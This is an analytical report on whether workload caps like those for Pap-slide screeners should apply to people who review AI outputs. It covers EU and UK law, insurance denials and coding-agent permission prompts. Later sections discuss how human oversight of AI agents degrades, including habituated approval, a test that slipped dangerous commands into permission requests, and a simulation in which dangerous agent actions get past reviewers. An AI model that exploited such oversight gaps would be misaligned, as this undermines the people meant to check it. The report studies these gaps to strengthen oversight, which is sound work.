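FSIS also found *Salmonella* in 1.63 percent of samples from the six plants, almost the same as the 1.66 percent it estimated nationally in 2010 and 2011. This is some evidence that faster lines did not increase contamination. The Safe Food Coalition's *SFC Comments on Swine Line Speed rule* (2026) objects that the 2019 rule also replaced *Salmonella* performance standards for whole carcasses with tests chosen by each plant. It argues that the agency does not adequately protect consumers from pork-borne illness.

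The Meat Institute, the trade association for meat packers, supports both 2026 proposals. Its *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry* stresses that inspectors can slow or stop any line. This power is useful when a herd is visibly sick or carcasses arrive badly prepared, but less useful against ordinary misses, because an inspector who overlooks a lesion doesn't know there was a reason to slow down. A fixed maximum line speed works even when nobody has noticed a problem.

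FSIS now argues that it has no power to regulate the safety of plant workers and, citing a 2025 Supreme Court decision, that it need not analyze effects outside its authority. If courts agree, a new rule without a limit could not be struck down for the same reason as the old one. As of August 10, 2026, the government's online code did not contain the proposed wording. eCFR's *Establishment responsibilities under the new swine slaughter inspection system* still included the 2019 clause lifting the limit, although the court had struck down that clause five years earlier, so a plant manager who relied on that page alone would think there was no maximum.

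### Prescriptions per shift

Pharmacists check each prescription for the wrong drug, the wrong dose and dangerous combinations. A North Carolina rule that took effect in July 1996 forbids them to dispense so many drugs in an hour or a day that they endanger the public. The rule, quoted in Carolina Journal's *Court Rules on Pharmacist Hours*, sets no numerical limit and also applies to the pharmacy's owner. Justia's *North Carolina Administrative Code* still listed it in 2024, under the title "Excessive dispensing of prescription drugs".

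North Carolina's pharmacy board treated 150 prescriptions a day as a threshold. It could discipline a pharmacist or pharmacy if an error occurred after the pharmacist had passed that number. The state Court of Appeals upheld this power, according to Drug Topics' *North Carolina court upholds pharmacy board power* (2004).

A student forum thread, *Varying state rules and laws*, quotes the board's explanation of the figure. The board relied on a November 1996 conference of pharmacy regulators, where experts said a pharmacist could safely dispense at most 10 to 20 prescriptions an hour. A vice president of a national pharmacy chain said his company's standard was five minutes per prescription for the technical work alone.

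For a pharmacist working eight hours, the threshold of 150 prescriptions is near the top of the experts' range, at almost 19 an hour, or 3.2 minutes each. Over 12 hours, it is 12.5 an hour, which happens to match the pace of the Pap test limit. At the chain's five minutes per prescription, the technical work would take 12.5 hours, so a pharmacist could reach the threshold in a normal shift only if technicians did much of it. Like the 100-slide limit, the board's number came from professional opinion.

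Under the board's approach, a pharmacist who fills 200 prescriptions without a mistake would normally face no discipline, whereas a cytotechnologist who reads 101 slides has broken the slide limit even if every reading is correct. The board's approach lets fast, accurate pharmacists keep working, and the board doesn't have to audit every pharmacy's daily total.

It depends on someone discovering the error. That is more likely in a pharmacy than in a cytology laboratory, because a patient may notice an unfamiliar pill or fall ill within days, while a missed lesion can stay hidden for years. But many dispensing errors cause no obvious harm, and a pharmacist who has passed 150 has an extra reason not to report one.

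The board also tried to limit pharmacists' hours, but the Court of Appeals ruled against it. Judge Sanford Steelman dissented, arguing that continuous hours do affect a pharmacist's accuracy and citing the 1996 rule in support. The board seems to have eventually won, since the forum thread describes a 12-hour daily limit as a rule in force.

Most states set no numerical limit on how many prescriptions a pharmacist may handle. One likely reason is that some prescriptions take much more work than others. A routine refill may need only a quick check, while a new drug for someone who already takes ten others can require a call to the doctor. The work also depends on how much technicians and machines do. A strict cap could leave patients without medicine when the only pharmacist on duty reaches it, whereas a laboratory can usually keep a Pap slide until the next day with little risk.

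States often regulate staffing instead. ACHC's *Board of Pharmacy Rules* describes an Arkansas rule that allows up to four support staff for each supervising pharmacist. The rule doesn't limit how many prescriptions those staff prepare, so a looser ratio may increase the pharmacist's workload, since more staff can prepare more prescriptions to check. In 2021, California barred chain pharmacies from setting quotas for pharmacists' work, which addresses pressure from employers but doesn't set a maximum.

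### Machines per remote operator

Limits on remote operators cap how many machines one person may supervise at once. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) standard rules for small drones bar a person from flying more than one at a time without a waiver. The FAA has granted such waivers for light shows in which one pilot controls hundreds of drones. Those flights follow a planned route over a closed area, so they are poor evidence about deliveries across a city.

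In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. A delivery company with the simpler of two kinds of approval could have up to 100 drones active at once. That limit would apply to the company's fleet and would not cap how many drones one employee could supervise, so two companies of the same size could staff their control rooms very differently.

California's 2018 rules for testing cars without a driver required a communication link between the car and a trained remote operator, but did not limit the number of cars per operator. China's Ministry of Transport set a limit in its trial guidelines of December 2023, which require at least one remote safety operator for every three fully automated taxis.

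A company can easily check its own ratio of vehicles to remote operators because it knows how many vehicles are on the road and who is on duty. An outside inspector would need the same records and would also have to know what the operators were doing, since someone who is on a break or writing up an incident is on duty but cannot answer a call. Companies have a strong reason to seek more vehicles per operator, because automation saves little money if each operator can supervise only a few.

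### Two calls at the same time

A daily cap works for slides because slides can wait. If two arrive together, the cytotechnologist reads one and then the other. Cervical cancer usually takes years to develop, so an hour's delay makes no difference to the patient. The cap therefore only needs to limit the total amount of work, regardless of when it arrives.

Suppose instead that one operator supervises ten driverless cars, and two call for help at 8 a.m. One has stopped behind a fallen branch, and the other is blocking an ambulance. Each problem takes three minutes to solve. If the operator helps the car behind the branch first, the ambulance waits three minutes before anyone looks at the second problem. If these were the only two calls that day, the operator would have worked for six minutes, far below any plausible daily cap, but the delay would still have been dangerous.

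This can happen often even when the operator has plenty of spare time. Suppose each car needs help for three minutes in every hour, or 5 percent of the time, and the calls come at random. Ten cars create 30 minutes of work an hour, so the operator is free half the time. When one car calls, the chance that none of the other nine needs help is 0.95 to the ninth power, or 63 percent. The other 37 percent of calls arrive when the operator is busy. Over an eight-hour shift the operator would take about 80 calls, which is within a cap of 100, but about 30 of them would have to wait.

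The number of operators who share the calls matters as much as the ratio. In the next table, a call has to wait if the other cars already need every operator on duty.

| Operators | Cars | Cars per operator | Calls that must wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 percent |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 37 percent |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 25 percent |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 3 percent |

Ten operators who share 100 cars keep fewer callers waiting than one operator with three cars, even though each of the ten covers more than three times as many cars. A strict ratio could therefore require a large company to hire people it does not need, while a small company could meet the same ratio and still answer slowly. The calculation leaves out how one delayed call holds up the next, so the true figures would be somewhat higher.

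Sharing operators across a fleet helps only when requests for help are independent, and many problems affect a whole fleet at once. On December 20, 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The robotaxi company Waymo said its cars treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes send staff a request to confirm it is safe to go. These requests spiked during the outage, and delays in answering them added to the traffic jams. If 30 of 100 cars request help within the same minute, ten operators who need three minutes per request will take nine minutes to clear the queue.

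A ratio also does not limit the total workload. If a software fault made each of the ten cars call three times as often, their operator would have 90 minutes of work every hour, and the company would still comply with a limit of ten. The operator could keep up only by spending less than three minutes on each call, which is the kind of haste the slide limit is meant to prevent. To prevent both haste and delay, a regulator would need to limit the calls one person handles and set a maximum waiting time, with enough spare staff to meet it when calls surge.

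Meat inspection and pharmacy work fall between slide screening and remote operation of driverless cars in how easily the work can be delayed. Carcasses cannot wait, but they arrive at a steady pace, and the inspector can stop the line. Prescriptions come in bursts and can usually wait, though customers at the counter may push the pharmacist to hurry. A remote operator can neither delay the work nor stop its flow unless the vehicles can stop safely and stay where they are until someone answers. A car in a parking space can do that, but a car on a railway crossing or a drone with a nearly empty battery can't.

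## What current rules and practice ask of people who review AI decisions

A few specialized rules already limit how much machine output one person may handle. A US cytotechnologist may read at most 200 AI-assisted Pap cases a day, and Chinese guidelines require at least one remote operator for every three driverless taxis. The European Union's AI Act, European and British data protection law, and several US state laws on health insurance require a person to oversee or make certain decisions, but none of them limits how many decisions that person may review in a day or sets a minimum time for each.

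### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A company cannot avoid these duties by having a person approve the results. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the European Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk".

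Article 14 covers how the provider, usually the system's developer, designs the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. The provider must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations.

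Some of these abilities take time to use. A reviewer with two seconds per case can press an override button but can hardly interpret the output first, so a regulator could argue that such a pace makes effective oversight impossible. But the provider only designs the system, and its customer decides how many cases each reviewer gets. A provider could therefore do everything Article 14 requires while its customers overload their staff.

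The customer, which the Act calls the deployer, has its own duties under Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Necessary support could reasonably include enough time to do the job, but the article does not mention time or workload. It also leaves the deployer free to organize its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures, which makes it harder to argue that the Act requires a certain number of staff.

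A provider could still set a numerical limit by stating a maximum number of reviews per day in its instructions for use, as US rules require of companies that make Pap imaging systems. Deployers must follow these instructions, and Article 14 lets providers specify oversight measures for deployers to carry out. But neither article requires a provider to set a limit, and one that sells its system as a way to save labor has little reason to do so.

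The Act is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

This rule sets a minimum number of reviewers per item but doesn't limit how many items each reviewer may check. If a system produces 1,000 matches a day, the deployer could comply by having two people each check all of them in eight hours, at less than 29 seconds a match. The second check would add less protection than it seems to, because two people in a hurry are likely to miss the same difficult cases.

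### The delay until 2027 and 2028

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the new date is August 2, 2028.

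A lack of technical standards was one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A later standard could include guidance on workload, which would give providers a reason to address it even though the Act does not.

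### When a human review counts as meaningful

Data protection law already applies to many of the same decisions. With some exceptions, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organizations to make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people by automated means alone. A human reviewer takes a decision outside this ban only if the review is meaningful. Although a nominal reviewer does not change a system's classification under the AI Act, an organization that can pass one off as real escapes the GDPR's ban, so regulators have had to explain how to tell nominal review from meaningful review.

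The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has addressed workload most directly. Its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) warns that human intervention becomes less meaningful as the time for each decision shrinks, but adds that "there is no ideal time unit, as this depends on the context".

The draft describes an emphasis on efficiency as a danger, particularly when reviewers must review a set number of decisions each day. It suggests that organizations ask how long reviewers usually have, how many assessments they make on an average day, and whether there is a daily minimum. It treats a daily minimum as a warning sign but does not propose a cap.

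The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has a good reason not to name a number. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a payment as possible fraud because of a misplaced comma, which a person would quickly recognize as a typing error. A complicated benefits case could take hours. However, an employer can use the same flexibility to defend almost any pace as suitable for its context. The authority announced the final guidance in July 2025, in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

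The British regulator, the ICO, published *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* in draft in March 2026. Under the draft, a reviewer must consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. The reviewer must do this for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions remain fully automated. Organizations should also record how the reviewer was involved.

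Reviewing every decision protects people whom a sample would miss, but it takes a lot of work. An organization that makes 10,000 such decisions a day would need about 104 people to spend five minutes on each, if they did nothing else for eight hours. With ten people, each decision would get 29 seconds. The draft doesn't set a minimum time or a maximum caseload, so the organization can choose either staffing level if it can show that the reviews are real. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

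The ICO has also looked at what happens when reviewers have too many cases. Employers told it that their hiring tools only supported decisions, because managers reviewed the scores and chose the candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its report on recruitment, found that managers were unlikely to look at the answers of low-scoring applicants. In its case study, a manager concentrates on candidates the tool marks green and glances at those marked red before rejecting them. Although a person clicked the button, the ICO regards those rejections as fully automated.

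This is the closest any of the guidance comes to setting a minimum review time. A glance does not count as a review, even if the employer calls it one. An employer that does not want to slow down its reviews can instead accept that the decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

The ICO's case also shows why average review time can be misleading. A manager who spends ten minutes on each of 20 green candidates and two seconds on each of 180 red ones averages just over a minute per application, which might look adequate. But a reviewer would need to read the red applications to discover that the tool had scored someone too low. A good candidate rejected after two seconds is unlikely to be reviewed again, as is a Pap slide wrongly called normal.

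Penalties for having no human review can be large. In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber almost €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the deactivations followed low customer ratings or suspicions of fraud, and 171 French drivers had complained. Uber has appealed. The case concerned decisions that no person made, so it did not test how fast a reviewer can work before the review stops being meaningful.

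### How regulators suggest testing reviewers

Regulators have proposed checking reviewers' results, which could reveal that reviewers are working too fast even without a fixed limit. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, recommends tracking how often reviewers detect errors and how often they override the system. Its *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) also recommends that more than one person independently review high-impact decisions, such as disciplinary proceedings.

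Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches all 20 and changes nothing else has an override rate of 2 percent, and one who catches only five has a rate of 0.5 percent. A manager who doesn't know how many recommendations were wrong can't tell whether the second reviewer is careless or the system is more accurate than expected.

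Measuring how well reviewers catch errors requires cases with known answers. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* reports that the Dutch draft suggests giving reviewers deliberately misleading cases to see whether they notice. US agencies rejected hidden tests of this kind for cytology, but such tests should be easier to arrange for decisions that reviewers see only on a screen. An employer could run them at different workloads to find the point at which its reviewers start to miss errors.

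The Dutch draft also suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer. This makes it harder to approve recommendations without thinking, but it takes longer, so an employer would have to reduce the number of cases or add staff.

### Clinicians who must decide insurance denials

US health insurers often refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting AI or other software make that judgment. A licensed physician or other qualified health professional must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances.

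The law specifies who must decide and what they must consider, but it doesn't set a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per day. When SB 1120 passed, California already generally required insurers to decide ordinary treatment requests within five business days and urgent ones within 72 hours. These deadlines prevent harmful delays, but they also put pressure on reviewers when requests pile up, because an insurer can meet them either by hiring more doctors or by making its current ones work faster.

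Other states followed in 2025. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment. Texas's SB 815 bars automated systems from making adverse decisions, even in part. Nebraska's LB 77 bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial. Maryland's HB 820 requires insurers to review their AI tools' performance at least every quarter. None of these four laws limits how many cases a reviewer may handle per day or sets a minimum time per case.

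Arizona's wording is the most useful against hasty review, because a doctor who signs a batch of denials at once has not reviewed each one individually. But a doctor who opens each file for ten seconds could claim to have reviewed them individually. To prove otherwise, a regulator would need records of how long each file was open and evidence of how long a proper review takes.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second average

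The best-known figure for the pace of such reviews comes from Rucker, Miller and Armstrong's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023). Using the insurer's internal documents, they reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

A computer system called PxDx checked the procedure on each claim and the patient's diagnosis against Cigna's list of accepted combinations, and flagged the claims that did not match. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims.

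At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At one minute each, they would have taken 5,000 hours. The work probably didn't exhaust the doctors, since even one who denied 60,000 claims in a month at that speed would have spent only 20 hours on them. A limit of a few hundred claims a day would therefore have made the practice impossible, but a limit on working hours would have made no difference.

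Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, that sped up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures. It also said the system reviewed claims only after treatment, so it did not stop anyone from receiving care. This last point is fair, but a patient whose claim Cigna denied could still have to pay the bill.

The 1.2-second average is strong evidence that the doctors did not examine individual records, but much weaker evidence about how many denials were wrong. If a claim clearly lacked an eligible diagnosis, a longer look at the same two codes might have changed nothing. But a doctor who had time to open the patient's record might have found a good reason for the procedure.

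Even before SB 1120, California required a physician or other qualified professional to make medical-necessity denials, and that rule was in force when Cigna's doctors were signing claims in bulk. SB 1120 is more explicit about what the reviewer must consider, but an insurer that ignored the earlier requirement could try to satisfy the new one with the same quick signature.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. At that stage a court asks whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation, so the ruling did not establish how long the doctors had spent or should have spent.

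### How often people approve coding agents' requests

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask for permission before they change a file or run a command, so the user may have to make dozens of small decisions in an afternoon. The user needs no professional license to make these decisions, and no law limits how many they may make.

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission requests. The company was introducing a feature that lets software make some of these decisions, and it argued that people stop paying attention when they have to approve so many requests. This is plausible, but the approval rate doesn't show it. The rate would be 93 percent if users reviewed perfectly and refused the seven requests in every 100 that were harmful, but it could also be 93 percent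 if they approved everything without reading until the agent did something that annoyed them.

To distinguish these cases, Anthropic would need to report how many of the approved actions were harmful and how long users looked at each request. Planting a few harmful requests in a controlled test would directly measure users' sensitivity. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the conclusion, since a high approval rate makes permission requests look like interruptions of little value.

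Users can also stop reviewing individual actions. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with hundreds of sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for newer users.

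Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This could be a sensible use of attention, because most steps in a coding task are trivial, but it could also mean that users notice a harmful command only after the agent has run it. The interruption rate does not show which is more common, since people also interrupt an agent to add information or because they have changed their minds.

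### The load of reviewing AI-written code

In many software teams, a colleague must review each set of code changes, called a pull request, before it is merged into the product. AI lets programmers produce these changes faster, but someone still has to read them. For *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, studied records from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests than those that used it little, and their review times were 91 percent longer.

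If the number of reviewers stays the same, 98 percent more pull requests means almost twice as many per reviewer. The longer review times suggest that reviewers became a bottleneck. They don't show that reviewers read more carefully, because a pull request can wait a day and then be read for two minutes. Project software records when a review started and finished, but usually not how long anyone spent reading.

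The comparison also can't establish that AI caused the whole difference, since teams that adopt AI early may already have been busier or faster. Faros AI didn't measure how many defects each reviewer missed at different workloads. A company could measure that by running a trial like the one by Elsheikh and colleagues, with code instead of Pap slides.

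## How a cap on AI reviewers would work and where it would fail

Two recent proposals would limit the workload of AI reviewers (people who check AI systems' outputs or actions), but neither sets a number of items per day. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) advise organizations to set a maximum review load for each reviewer that depends on the period and the risk of the work. If the load exceeds the maximum, the organization should slow its AI agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Each organization would choose its own figure, so the proposal resembles the individual limits in cytology more than the federal cap of 100 slides.

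Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, would instead cap reviewers' time at institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone may submit documents and AI has made them easy to write. In the paper's example, a patent office limits its examiners to a combined 100 hours of review a week and carries unfinished work over to the next week. A submission counts as finished only after someone has reviewed it to the required depth. Without that condition, a manager could demand twice as many decisions in the same 100 hours.

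A legal cap on AI reviewers would have to specify the same details as the cytology slide cap, starting with what counts as one item.

### What counts as one item

A slide is easy to count because it is a physical object that carries one patient's cells. The slide cap would transfer with little change to AI decisions that come in equally clear units. An insurance denial or a rejected job application, for example, concerns one person, so a law could count each person as one item even if a doctor signs 50 denials at once.

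Coding agents have no unit of work equivalent to a slide. An agent can ask permission for 20 commands one at a time, or put them all in a script and ask once. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains. If each request counted as one item, developers could stay under the cap by making agents ask less often about larger pieces of work.

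Patent applicants have apparently responded to a count by putting more into each counted item. In 2008 the European Patent Office introduced extra fees for applications with many claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent covers. Naito cites research that found that applications then had fewer claims but no narrower protection.

Larger items are not always harder to review. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them but 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. Plans may be wrong more often, but a person can also compare a plan with what they wanted, which is difficult with an isolated command.

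Even with a clear unit, the time needed to review each item can vary widely. The FDA could count an AI-assisted Pap case as half a slide because the cases are all of one kind. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), compares two tasks involving a photo of someone driving. Confirming that the person is driving takes less time than judging whether they are breaking the law. The EDPS asks organizations to give reviewers sufficient time but does not specify how much.

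The weights might also have to differ between AI systems that do the same task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability target, one system needed human review of 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. The first needed about a third more review, a difference nobody could have predicted from their accuracy.

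### A staffing example

The share of items that need a closer look has a large effect on how many people a company needs. In the following example, all the figures are invented. A company's AI system produces 10,000 outputs a day. A reviewer gives each one a quick check, which takes 1.5 minutes, and spends 12 more minutes on any that need a full investigation. If *p* is the share investigated, the average time per item in minutes is:

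1.5 + 12*p*

Dividing the 480 minutes in eight hours by this average gives the number of items one person can handle. Faison described the same method for machine-assisted Pap slides.

| Share investigated | Average time per item | Items per person in eight hours | Reviewers for 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 3.3 minutes | 145 | 69 |
| 30 percent | 5.1 minutes | 94 | 107 |

Suppose a regulator sets the cap at 145 items when 15 percent of items need investigation, and an update to the AI system then doubles that share. A reviewer would need 12.3 hours to handle 145 items properly. If she finished them in eight hours, she would still be within the cap but would have about six minutes for each investigation instead of 12.

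A weighted cap would adjust to the new mix. If a quick check counts as one unit, an item that also needs an investigation counts as nine, because it takes 13.5 minutes in total. The daily maximum is then 320 units, which a reviewer reaches after about 94 items if 30 percent of them need investigation.

But the weights would also give her a reason to ignore her doubts, as they do for machine-screened Pap slides. The incentive is stronger here, because one investigation uses as much of her allowance as eight more quick checks. The company could remove this incentive by giving the investigations to a separate team. If 15 percent of items needed investigation, 32 people could do the quick checks and 38 the investigations, for a total of 70, one more than before. In practice the company would need somewhat more people, because the investigators would have to read each item afresh.

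### Time, records and inspection

Software could enforce a minimum review time more easily than a laboratory can. A review program can record when someone opens and closes each item and keep the approval button inactive until a set time has passed. These controls don't show whether the person spent that time reading the item.

Recorded times can be misleading. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, comparing the earlier and later reviews of each of 400 people. The median time between the submission of the code and the review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which an employer could present as a sign of greater care. But the approval rate also rose, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and reviewers wrote 22 percent fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first.

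Most of the extra hours were probably waiting time. Yu and colleagues think reviewers had fallen into a habit of approving, partly because approval rates for code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects. However, the study did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code. If that quality improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more and comment less.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) normally limits airport staff who screen cabin bags by X-ray to 20 minutes of continuous image review, after which they must stop reviewing for at least ten minutes. The rule applies only when images arrive without interruption. Unlike the slide cap, it addresses fading attention within a shift, but it doesn't limit how many bags a screener can clear in 20 minutes.

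An AI reviewer could need both kinds of protection, and providing both would be expensive. If the reviewers in the staffing example followed the airport schedule, each would have 320 minutes of review time a day. With 15 percent of items investigated, each could handle 96 items a day, so the company would need 105 reviewers instead of 69. Some of the added cost would be offset if reviewers did other useful work during the breaks.

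Individual limits would work well in a company with many reviewers and a supervisor who can compare them. The supervisor would need to reassess the limits more often than every six months, the maximum interval federal law allows for cytology, because an update to the AI system can suddenly change the work. A programmer who approves her own agent's requests, like a pathologist who works alone, has no supervisor to set a limit and could raise her own whenever it became inconvenient.

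Records are easier to keep for AI review than for slides, and they can contain more. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking approvals per hour, time per item, the age of the queue and the share of decisions that reviewers override. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, also asks organizations in its *Human review* guidance to log the reason for each override. An automatic log would also prevent breaches like those in San Antonio, since the program could stop sending work to a reviewer who had reached her individual limit.

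Such a log would not cover a reviewer's work for other companies. A freelance reviewer could reach the cap at one company in the morning and start again at another in the afternoon. US cytology law requires screeners to report their work at other laboratories, but AI reviewers have no professional license and often no fixed workplace, so an inspector would have trouble finding the second employer.

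An outside inspector would also need access to the company's logs and enough technical knowledge to recognize altered or incomplete ones. A country could require certified premises, as in cytology, for particular uses such as insurance denials, where regulators already license the companies. Requiring them for the millions of people who use coding agents would be much harder.

### Errors that a second reviewer also misses

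Rereading slides called normal can reveal screening errors because the abnormal cells are still on the slide, but an AI system's error may not be visible in its output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise the agent while it works.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in their reviews while missing silent defects, which cause no obvious failure. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. If a second reviewer ran the same checks, the two would agree, and the company would record a low error rate.

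### What a cap would prevent

The best argument for a cap is that it protects reviewers from pressure to work faster. California's 75-slide law failed in the 1980s because screeners could volunteer to exceed the limit, and an AI reviewer who is paid per item or fears losing her job would have the same reason to volunteer. A cap that she can't waive gives her grounds to refuse extra work.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that government agencies, like companies, can press reviewers to work too fast. Between 2016 and 2019 the government used software to compare the income welfare recipients had reported with their tax records, and sent debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to EDPS, many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. A cap would have made such targets harder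 to set, but it could not have made staff willing to challenge a notice.

Evidence from outside cytology also suggests that less time leads to worse review. US patent examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. Naito cites research that found promoted examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and that those patents were less likely to be valid. The comparison is useful because, like the two Pap trials, it follows people as their allotted time changes.

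Anthropic found a similar decline within single sessions. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. If the number of requests caused this decline, a cap of 50 would have prevented the worst of it.

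An inspector can also check compliance with a cap by comparing a reviewer's daily total with the limit, without knowing how accurate the reviewer is. A regulator could therefore apply a cap from the first day, while researchers were still working out how to measure performance.

### Objections to a cap

Nobody knows how many AI outputs a person can review well in a day, so any cap would be arbitrary. The slide cap had this weakness too and still ruled out the worst quotas. But the regulators who wrote it could consult people who had read Pap tests for decades. People have much less experience reviewing AI outputs, and the work covers so many tasks that a single cap would be far too high for some and too low for others.

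Naito would set a separate limit for each type of task. An institution would plot its reviewers' workloads against their errors, such as wrong approvals and decisions later reversed, and keep workloads below the point where errors begin to rise. This is a sensible way to choose a number, but it requires accuracy data that a simple cap doesn't need. Regulators could start with a rough outer limit and refine it. A minimum average of one minute per insurance denial would be arbitrary too, but it would have ruled out the 1.2-second average reported at Cigna.

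A cap can also become a target, as it apparently did in some cytology laboratories. This is more likely when software shows a manager each person's count in real time. A ban on targets would be as hard to enforce as the federal ban, but an inspector with access to the logs could look for signs of a hidden quota. If most reviewers finished every day within a few items of the maximum, and the busiest investigated the smallest share of doubtful cases, the inspector would have good reason to question them.

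The most difficult objection is that AI output can outgrow any workforce. Naito calculates the total load by multiplying the number of items by the time each one needs. If the load grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the review staff once delays overload by only 2.6 years. After five years of such growth, the company in the staffing example would need about 256 reviewers, up from 69.

A cap would then force the company to limit its use of AI or leave some outputs unreviewed. Naito considers this an advantage because an overloaded institution rations its attention anyway. Without a cap, it reviews everything badly, and nobody outside can see the decline. A cap makes the backlog visible, so the institution has to decide openly what to review first.

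His argument is persuasive for a patent office, which cannot control how many applications arrive. It is even stronger for a company that runs its own AI system, since the company can produce fewer outputs. But if a benefits agency caps how many cases each reviewer may screen and the backlog grows, people who qualify for help will wait longer for it.

A cap protects people only if unreviewed items have to wait, as slides do. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a case where they don't. Software gave risk scores to 125 actions by a coding agent, 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, and sent the riskier ones to a reviewer. In one version, the reviewer was fully reliable for the first 25 actions and then became less reliable with each one. When the software sent her every action, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 percent when it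 sent her 64 percent of the actions.

This result supports the idea that more review can be less safe, but it follows from Turan's assumptions about fatigue, and he did not test real reviewers. The result also counts against a strict cap. The best policy sent the reviewer 80 actions, more than the 25 she could review at full reliability, because the software was poor at recognizing danger. If a cap had stopped her at 25 and the other 100 actions had gone ahead, at least 58 of the 83 dangerous actions (70 percent) would have got through.

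A reviewer with plenty of time can still miss an error she cannot see or does not understand. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists three conditions for catching errors: how detectable they are, how able the overseer is to identify them, and how well the available interventions work. More time can help with the first two, but only up to a point. In Anthropic's test, people who had seen few earlier requests still approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Fatigue from a long session cannot explain most of those approvals, so a cap would not have prevented them.

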